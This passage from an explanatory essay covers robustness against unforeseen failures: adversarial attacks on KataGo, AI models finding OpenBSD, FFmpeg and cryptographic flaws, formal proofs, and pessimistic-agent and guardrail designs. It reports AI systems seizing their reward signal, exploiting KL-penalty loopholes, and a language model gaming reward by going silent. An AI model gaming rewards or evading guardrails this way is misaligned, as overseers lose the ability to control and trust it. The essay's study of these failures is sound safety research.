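The amount of search varied between these tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Most of the new attackers used a variation on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on some of them did not carry over to others. One attacker instead found a new way to get KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games at a moderate level of search.

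The defences did make attacks require more computing power. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with under 5 percent of KataGo's computing power won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Examining more positions didn't always help so much. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that employed several of the researchers, reports in *Beyond the Board* (2024) that an attacker won 27 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker won 56 percent at the same setting against the May 2024 version, which had trained on more of these positions.

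Nobody has a guarantee for Go comparable to randomized smoothing. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to calculate a program's worst result exactly. Tseng and colleagues still think that a robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and during the nine rounds finding attacks took 18 times as much as fixing them. The defence might therefore catch up if many different attacks could be generated with less computing. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it, since all these attackers had a fixed program to work against. Language-model safeguards face the same difficulty because, as *AutoDojo* (2026) points out, the attacker moves last and can adapt to whatever the developer has deployed.

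In an earlier essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve this problem before AI transforms the world, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. These were subjective guesses, and the definition of "solved" was lenient. The problem would count as solved even if attackers could still cheat an AI out of a little in every trade, as long as they couldn't cause a catastrophe.

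In its essay, FAR.AI was mainly concerned about AI systems that train or check other AI systems, like the graders that Turner expects a powerful actor to fool. It therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when the checker can be fooled, over trying to build a checker that nothing can fool.

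## Hardened software and encryption after AI learned to find flaws

KataGo learned its own way of judging positions, so nobody could have found its mistake about rings by reading its code. Operating systems and encryption are a harder test of the premise that capability gains expose loopholes nobody knew of, because people designed them line by line, expected attacks, and in some cases spent decades looking for errors. In 2026, AI models searched that same code and mathematics for flaws.

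### A crash in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers put security first. They treat any bug that can crash the system as a security flaw, however exotic. Arbital cites this as a model because a crash shows that the code can behave in ways its authors did not intend, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections.

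When one computer sends data to another, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. If a report covers a gap, OpenBSD deletes that gap, and if a report starts beyond everything reported so far, OpenBSD adds a new gap at the end of the list. A report that did both could delete the only gap on the list and leave nothing to attach the new one to, which would crash the machine. Such a report looks impossible, because it would have to start both before the gap and after the latest byte reported.

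But the numbers wrap around after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the gap starts at 12 o'clock and the latest reported byte is at 1. OpenBSD would treat a report that starts at half past six as starting both before the gap and after the latest byte, because half past six is five and a half hours before 12 and five and a half hours after 1. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, so an attacker could send such a report.

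OpenBSD's rule about crashes couldn't help until somebody discovered this crash. The missing check was usually harmless by itself, but Arbital recommends fixing even harmless failures, since a clever attacker can combine several into a dangerous one. Rejecting every report with an implausible start would have prevented the crash, even if the programmers had never thought of the clock trick.

The result is also some evidence in OpenBSD's favour. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen other findings, but the worst was this crash, which doesn't let an attacker take over the machine. On FreeBSD, a related system, the model wrote an exploit that gave complete control to an attacker who hadn't logged in. One comparison can't show that OpenBSD's habits made the difference, but defenders of those habits would predict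 this result.

### The same code and a better searcher

FFmpeg, a program that reads and writes video, is among the most heavily tested software in the world. Much of the testing consists of feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that all this testing had missed.

FFmpeg divides each frame of video into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the frame belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mark parts that don't belong to any slice yet. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, but if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice is number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an unassigned part for part of that slice and writes data where it shouldn't. Random files will almost never contain such a frame, but anyone who reads the code closely can notice that the number has two meanings. Yudkowsky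 drew the same contrast with his one-kilobyte program. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the flaw as critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to do more than crash FFmpeg.

The loophole in OpenBSD was already in the code before there was a model that could find it. Anthropic also tested how well two models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. One could object that Anthropic simply paid for more searching than anyone had before, and that a patient human expert might have found the same flaws, but the Firefox results suggest that the newer model was also more capable. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for this task. The ability came from general improvements in coding,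 reasoning and working independently, which fits the third premise's account of how new exploits will arrive.

### A hundred thousand flaws

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count put the total at 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Glasswing accounts for little of the surge, since VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws, or about 0.5 percent.

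Attackers have used about 1.4 percent of published flaws. This share has stayed steady while the total has doubled, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. Other counts suggest slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

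Google's researchers think the increase comes from attackers getting faster at exploiting flaws that have already been fixed, rather than from a surge in flaws unknown to the software's makers. When a company publishes a patch, an AI can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what was wrong, and help attack machines whose owners have been slow to install the patch.

Fixing flaws also takes much longer than finding them. On November 2, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 percent), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A separate public ledger marked 5,087 flaws as disclosed and only 217 as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calls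 this "a staggering failure". He adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine.

Some of this criticism is unfair. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no human has reviewed, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. Anthropic later reported 629 confirmed patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even so, that is about 12 percent of the flaws it had disclosed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company can't find enough people to check its models' findings.

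Researchers at Cisco Talos, the source of Hinton's figures, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If so, software has a large but limited stock of flaws, and patching can eventually succeed. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, because they can search new code before releasing it. But the size of that stock depends on what the searcher is able to find. Someone who had tested FFmpeg with random files until the crashes stopped might have concluded that few flaws were left.

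### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof that a program is correct holds no matter who searches the program for flaws. Such proofs are also the closest software engineers come to meeting the worst-case standard, and researchers had tested how well they work long before 2026.

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. CompCert is a compiler for the C language whose developers used a computer to check a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside compilers in everyday use. They generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers, and compared what the translated programs did. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers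 hadn't known about.

The researchers also found bugs in CompCert, but outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in the unverified code that first reads the C program. Others came from the mathematical description of one type of processor, which left out a limit on how large a number could be in a certain instruction. CompCert therefore produced code that was correct according to the description but contained numbers too large for the real processor. After the developers fixed the reported bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong translations. CompCert was the only compiler the researchers tested with this result.

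Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that keep several computers in agreement, each with a proof that it does so correctly, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proven part to the network and the disk | 11 |
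| The specification, which says what "correct" means | 3 |
| The tools that check the proof | 2 |
| The proven protocols themselves | 0 |

Some of these bugs were serious. In one system, a client could insert extra commands into a request because the unverified code didn't handle special characters properly. In another, a crash in the proof checker could cause an incorrect program to pass verification. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, although unverified systems of this kind often have such errors.

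Some programming languages rule out the memory errors behind the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to test a program, written in one of these languages, that lets many customers share one computer while keeping them apart. The program has to control the hardware directly, so its programmers had switched off the language's protection in a few places, and the model found a flaw in one of them. A malicious customer could easily have used the flaw to crash the shared computer, but the model couldn't use it to take control.

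The proofs worked, in the sense that nobody found a failure they had ruled out. They also showed where to look for other failures, since attackers could target only a small amount of connecting code and a list of assumptions. But a stronger searcher can still find errors in those assumptions, even if a computer has checked every step of the proof. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green warns that a machine-checked proof is very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that judging whether the statement is the right one often takes human experts.

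### SIKE and the theorem from 1997

Modern encryption relies on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. For RSA, long the best-known method, that problem is finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. A big enough quantum computer could solve it, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent years choosing "post-quantum" replacements based on other problems. SIKE was one of the candidates.

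SIKE grew out of a 2011 proposal, and its designers submitted it to NIST in 2017. Each user's secret is a route between two mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Finding the route from its endpoints alone still seems very hard. But SIKE also needed each user to publish where the route sends certain points, so that two people could arrive at the same key. Its designers assumed that these points didn't help an attacker. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that they did help against some unusual variants of the scheme, but no one had extended his result to SIKE. In July 2022, NIST chose SIKE for a further round of study.

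Later that month, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used the extra points to break it. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 let them test whether a guess about part of the route was right. In the smallest version of SIKE, the secret has 137 digits in base 3, so there are 3¹³⁷ possibilities, or about 2 × 10⁶⁵. But an attacker who can check a few digits at a time, like the thief who timed the password checker, needs only a few hundred tests. The attack took about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

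Nobody had described this failure before, despite eleven years of review, so it is a fair example of an unknown unknown. But the theorem behind it had been in print for 25 years, and an expert in that branch of geometry might have seen the connection if cryptographers had asked the right question.

Some companies had already used SIKE on real traffic. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tried it on web connections, but they combined it with X25519, an older method based on a different problem about elliptic curves. The two computers agreed on one secret with each method, and mixed both secrets into the key:

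K = H(s_SIKE, s_X25519).

H is a one-way function like the one for passwords. Someone who breaks SIKE learns the first secret but still needs the second to compute K, so the connection is at least as safe as it would have been with X25519 alone. The engineers didn't need to know how SIKE might fail, or which method would fail first. But they lost the protection they had added SIKE to provide against future quantum computers, which could break X25519. Anyone who recorded those connections may be able to read them one day.

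### What AI found in the mathematics

Two people developed the attack on SIKE. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had also found new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures that NIST was evaluating. The model finished the work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a cipher that normally scrambles data in ten rounds. Neither attack affected systems in use. For AES, this was partly because its designers had included more rounds than were needed to resist the known attacks.

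On November 30, Anthropic published results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking lattice encryption means solving problems such as finding a grid point close to a given location. NIST's main post-quantum standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes the encryption more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore this pattern, and that cryptographers had assumed a structured lattice was about as hard to break as any other. Anthropic's algorithm, which needs a quantum computer, uses the pattern to solve some of these problems much faster when the lattice is extremely large.

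A panel of cryptographers assessed the results in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes people use, the new attack is far less effective than the old ones, which are already hopeless. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions, a scale the panel called "galactic". The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the pattern.

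In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They told the US government first and are keeping the methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the statement doesn't name the algorithms.

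According to the statement, these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Generations of cryptographers had searched that mathematics for flaws, and the best-funded attackers had strong reasons to do the same. A spy agency might have found a weakness and kept it secret, so we can't be sure that nobody knew. But two companies' models found weaknesses at about the same time, which suggests that the discoveries came from the new capability rather than one lucky idea. They are probably the best evidence so far for the third premise.

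### Longer keys

Longer keys are the traditional safety margin against better attacks. How much they help depends on how quickly the attacker's work grows with key length. The RSA figures in this table are standard estimates, and the SIKE figure comes from the running times Castryck and Decru reported.

| Method and attack | Key lengthened | Attacker's work multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, best published attack on ordinary computers | From 2,048 to 3,072 bits | About 65,000 |
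| RSA, attack on a quantum computer | From 2,048 to 3,072 bits | About 3.4 |
| SIKE, the 2022 attack | From the smallest version to the largest | About 20 |

SIKE's designers chose a generous security margin on the assumption that attacks would remain of the same general kind. The largest version was astronomically harder to break than the smallest using the attack they had in mind. A different kind of attack broke the smallest version in about an hour and the largest in about 21 hours.

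The lattice results are worrying for the same reason. In an invented example, the best attack on a lattice of size n needs 2^(n/4) steps, so doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸. If someone then discovers an attack that needs n^(log₂ n) steps, it also takes 2⁶⁴ steps at 256, but only 2⁸¹ at 512. The actual new attack has a formula of this second type, though it starts from a vastly higher number of steps. NIST's two main lattice standards don't grow in quite this way, because their stronger versions use more blocks of size 256 rather than bigger blocks. The attack does get much harder as the number of blocks increases, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the highest security level an application can support.

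*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) also allows a longer key, 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems whose owners can't upgrade yet. The guidance doesn't specify whether the newly discovered weaknesses concern RSA. If they do, the value of the extra 1,024 bits depends on a formula that the companies haven't published.

### Planning to replace what fails

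Designers of encryption already assume that an attacker knows the method, reads every message and never gives up. They then rely on one assumption, that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, and it can still be false. It was false for the encryption scheme SIKE, and it is also false, to an unknown extent, for cryptography that billions of people use.

Many cryptographers therefore plan for algorithms to fail. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives even if they are less efficient. Engineers know that an algorithm may break, even if they don't know how, so they can prepare for all such breaks without listing them.

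Combining encryption methods works only if they don't fail together. A few years ago, weaknesses in older methods and in lattice-based ones would have seemed unrelated, but the same AI models can now search for both. According to the joint statement, the post-quantum standards don't share the newly found weaknesses, so a combined system should still be secure for now.

Ryan advised people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake in a hurried change is a greater risk to their data than the new attack. Most systems, however, still depend on the older methods. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to move to them much faster. A presidential order from June had given US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI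 had expected their move to take several more years, but now aim to complete it in the first half of 2027.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because cryptographers are already choosing new algorithms and can discard the weak ones. He makes an exception if AI undermines all of the hard problems that encryption relies on, since cryptographers would then have nothing to move to.

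All of these measures need time between the discovery of a weakness and its use. Cryptographers had that time in 2022 and 2026 because the people who announced the weaknesses wanted them fixed. But a new algorithm can't protect messages that were encrypted with the old one and that an attacker has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

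## A formal agent that avoids events without precedent

A proof that a program is correct can rule out only the failures its specification describes. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) set out to design an agent that avoids failures its makers can't describe. Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, the reward-maximizing agent that would seize its own reward signal. The new agent also pursues reward, but it assumes the worst about anything new, and a mentor can choose actions for it. The mentor could be a person or a program already known to be safe.

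The agent starts with a collection of world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, and predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get for any series of actions. Each model also has a weight, which is the probability that it is true. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted events well gain weight at the expense of the others. At every step it then does four things:

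1. It takes models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
2. For each policy it could follow, it finds the lowest expected future reward that any model in this group predicts.
3. It picks the policy for which that lowest figure is highest.
4. It decides whether to follow this policy or let the mentor choose the next action.

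Here is an invented example with three models and two possible actions:

| Model | Weight | Reward for a novel action | Reward for a familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary agent would take the novel action, because its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent also takes the novel action. Models A and B have a total weight of 0.9, which is above β, and the lowest reward they predict for that action is 0.8. With β at 0.95, the agent also has to include model C. The worst case for the novel action is then 0, so the agent takes the familiar one.

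The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing one world-model at random according to the weights, and one guess about how the mentor behaves. If, under that model and guess, the mentor would get more reward than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst case of zero. Suppose β is 0.95, the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent draws model A, the mentor's advantage is 0.4, and the agent asks 20 percent of the time. With model B, the advantage is 0.3 and it asks 15 percent of the time. With model C, it never asks. Overall, it asks with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 16.5 percent. If the mentor takes the action and it turns out well, model C was wrong and loses its weight, so the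 agent can then take the action itself.

### Three theorems

All of Cohen and Hutter's main results assume that the true world is one of the agent's models and starts with nonzero weight. The two performance results also assume that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's guesses and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.

The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. More exactly, if V is the expected future reward from the agent's current position, then with probability 1 the lower limit of V(agent) − V(mentor) over time is at least zero. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Because it compares the two from the agent's current position, an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets the standard if the mentor couldn't get out either.

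The probability that the agent asks for help tends to zero, but its requests need not stop. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/t, for example, the agent would go on asking for ever.

The safety theorem is about events the agent has never seen. The collection must contain every world-model that a computer can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and a computer must be able to check whether the event has happened without exceeding those limits. For any such event E, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

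1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the starting weight of the true model and c is a positive number that depends on E. Either the mentor causes E first, or it probably never happens.

The proof constructs a twin of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The twin takes little more computing than the true model, so it is in the collection too. Their matching predictions keep the twin's weight at a fixed fraction c of the true model's until E happens. Misleading observations can reduce the true model's weight, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The twin therefore probably stays in the top group if β is close enough to 1. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst case of zero. The agent will choose a policy with a better worst case, as it did because of model C, or, if there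 is no such policy, ask the mentor.

The designers don't have to name E, because the collection contains a twin for every event that a computer can check within the limits. This is as close as anyone has come to a guarantee against unimagined failures. Causing E has no value to the agent, so the design also fits the reading of the worst-case standard in which a system never looks for a way out.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

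The designers have to choose β, and the right value depends on how complicated E is. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start can bring w close to 1, but it doesn't change c. Suppose each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's starting weight, and E takes 20 bits to describe. Then c is about one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 1 percent, the designers need a β of about 0.99999999. If β is only 0.99, the formula gives a negative number and so provides no guarantee.

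No β below 1 covers every event. Some limit is needed, because every action is new in some respect, if only in its date, and an agent that avoided everything new could never act. But designers who don't know what the catastrophe is may also not know how complicated it is.

Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. Their agent can avoid the extreme by ignoring the least likely models, but with a β of 0.99999999 it ignores very few. In a plainer account with the same title (michaelcohen 2020), Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah made the same criticism in a comment, but liked the general approach and thought people underrated how much safety an AI could gain just by not doing drastic things in new situations.

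Cohen suspects that a much lower level of pessimism would be enough to stop the agent from seizing its reward signal. Suppose the agent has one model in which reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which reward depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Taking over the keyboard is the best plan under the second model, but under the first it would upset the operators and earn very little reward. The agent will leave the keyboard alone as long as β is high enough to include both models. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument.

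### A truth outside the models

If the true world isn't among the models, the guarantee fails. In the three-model example, suppose the world has changed and the familiar action now earns nothing. None of the models includes this possibility, so the agent will still take the familiar action, even with β at 0.999.

Cohen and Hutter deal with this by letting the collection include every computable model, but no real computer could run the resulting agent. A practical version would need a much shorter list, which could easily omit a failure the designers never imagined. Cohen also worries that approximations might lose the safety results. One suggestion is to have an adversary look for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. The protection would then depend on how well the adversary searches.

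The theorem also covers only actions that cause E immediately. An agent might take a harmless-looking step today that leads to disaster next year. Taking a step that will probably lead to disaster also counts as an event, but checking for it requires predicting the future, which may take far more computation than the limits allow.

A mentor can also set a bad precedent. If the mentor once switches off an alarm and nothing bad happens, that outcome refutes the twin that predicted zero reward, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will leave the alarm on.

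Even a careful mentor can complete something the agent started. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although the reward is 1 for heads and only ½ for tails. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer who keeps count will eventually be 99 percent sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never have happened under the mentor alone. The moment the observer becomes that sure is an event without precedent, so if β is close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the agent almost certainly won't take the step that causes it. The mentor will take that step instead, with an ordinary toss of the coin, and the guarantee will hold even though the agent caused nearly all of the bias.

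### The same twin as a loophole

Developers of language models already have a rough way of keeping a system close to familiar behaviour. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while penalizing departures from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up

P_new × ln(P_new / P_base)

over everything the model might do. A model that always follows a plan to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

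Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty can fail when the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted people. Here the twin is a model of human behaviour. It agrees with an ordinary model until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will follow a plan for getting nearly the maximum reward. Both models predicted past behaviour equally well, so that behaviour isn't evidence against the twin. After the event, the base model therefore still gives the plan some probability, even if no person would ever follow it. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the agent can switch to the plan for a total penalty of at most 6.9, however long it follows the plan. Extra training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening.

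One experiment tested part of this argument on the open language model Mixtral. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It had a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL penalty came from the first few silences, because after those the base model assigned a higher probability to further silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching as better 89 percent of the time. With a budget of 10, the figure was still 85 percent. The experiment didn't test the whole theorem, because the silent policy was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

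Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the base model instead. Suppose three plausible models of a trusted person give these probabilities:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the three models assigns it, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model of the person is among the three, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. So any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. An agent with a finite budget can never delete the file, because one plausible model gives that action zero probability, and so the imitator does too.

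Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues would hesitate to use a simple group of models where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might omit something important. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people. The related quantilizer, which chooses at random among a trusted policy's better actions, has the same limitation.

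A more practical method builds pessimism into the reward model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary reward model did badly without a KL penalty, while those trained on a pessimistic one did better without the penalty than with it. This is useful evidence about reward hacking, but the method offers no guarantee about unprecedented events.

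### Bengio's cautious guardrails

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses similar reasoning to check another system's actions. It rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world predicts too high a risk of harm. Suppose three such theories, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, put the risk at 0, 1 and 50 percent. The weighted average is 5.3 percent, so a guardrail that allowed up to 10 percent would approve the action if it used the average, but reject it if it used the theory that predicts the highest risk.

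As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real risk is no higher than the highest estimate among them. That bound no longer applies if the true theory was never in the collection. With independent observations, the weights then settle on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall, but such a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still miss a rare disaster.

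The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if it pays out too much. The true theory was always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered, so the main assumption behind pessimism was true by design. Even so, pessimism had no clear advantage. At its most cautious settings, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking nearly every action. At moderate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The researchers also ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

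Bengio's larger project is Scientist AI, LawZero's attempt to build an intelligent system without goals of its own. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early proposal, has the system estimate risk across all plausible readings of an instruction, so that a loophole in one reading doesn't decide the outcome. The estimate is the expected risk rather than the worst case, so if disaster is certain under a reading with a weight of 0.1, that reading adds 10 percentage points.

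Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a theorem for the part of the system that makes predictions. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the risk of harm too much, and a predictor is dangerous if the whole system would still cause too much harm. The theorem says that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

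They group the possible untrained predictors by how far their predictions are from the ideal, and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For instance, a chatbot might harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1 percent chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single misunderstanding could cause all the errors at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown R to be small in any specific scenario. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about.

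This approach gives up some of what the 2020 agent offered. The designers have to name the harm they want to prevent, although they can do so in ordinary language. The guarantee also defines danger by what an ideal reasoner could infer from the training data rather than by what is true. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would reveal the hazards that matter. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even a perfect predictor could approve the action that causes it.

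They do suggest a way to test the claim that R is small. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

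## Safety factors, and a comparable margin for optimizing agents

Engineers also have to build things before they have evidence of every hazard. They usually add a safety margin, measured by a safety factor, which is the strength of a structure divided by the load its designers expect. The philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson defines the factor more generally in *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (2010), as the largest burden believed to do no damage divided by the largest burden allowed.

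Suppose designers expect a beam to carry 10 tonnes and make it strong enough for 30, a safety factor of 3. A flaw in the steel then removes 30 percent of the beam's strength, rust removes 20 percent of the rest, and a tenant loads it with 15 tonnes. The beam can still hold 30 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 16.8 tonnes, so it stands. With a safety factor of 1.5, it could hold only 8.4 tonnes and would break. The designers didn't have to foresee the flaw, the rust or the tenant, as long as their combined effect was smaller than a factor of 3.

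*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* gives the example of drivers, who keep a similar margin when they stay three seconds behind the car in front. Toxicologists often set the limit for people by dividing the highest dose that did animals no harm by a hundred. The size of the factor also depends on the drawbacks of making it larger. Airliner structures generally have a factor of only 1.5, because a larger one would add weight that the plane has to lift.

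### Errors that probability estimates leave out

Many engineers now use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways a system could fail and estimate the probability of each. This seems more rational than a rule of thumb, since nobody can work out the probability of a collapse from a safety factor of 3 alone.

Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), argue that engineers need both. Engineers can use probability estimates to decide which hazards to tackle first and to judge how much a safeguard helps. But they still need safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

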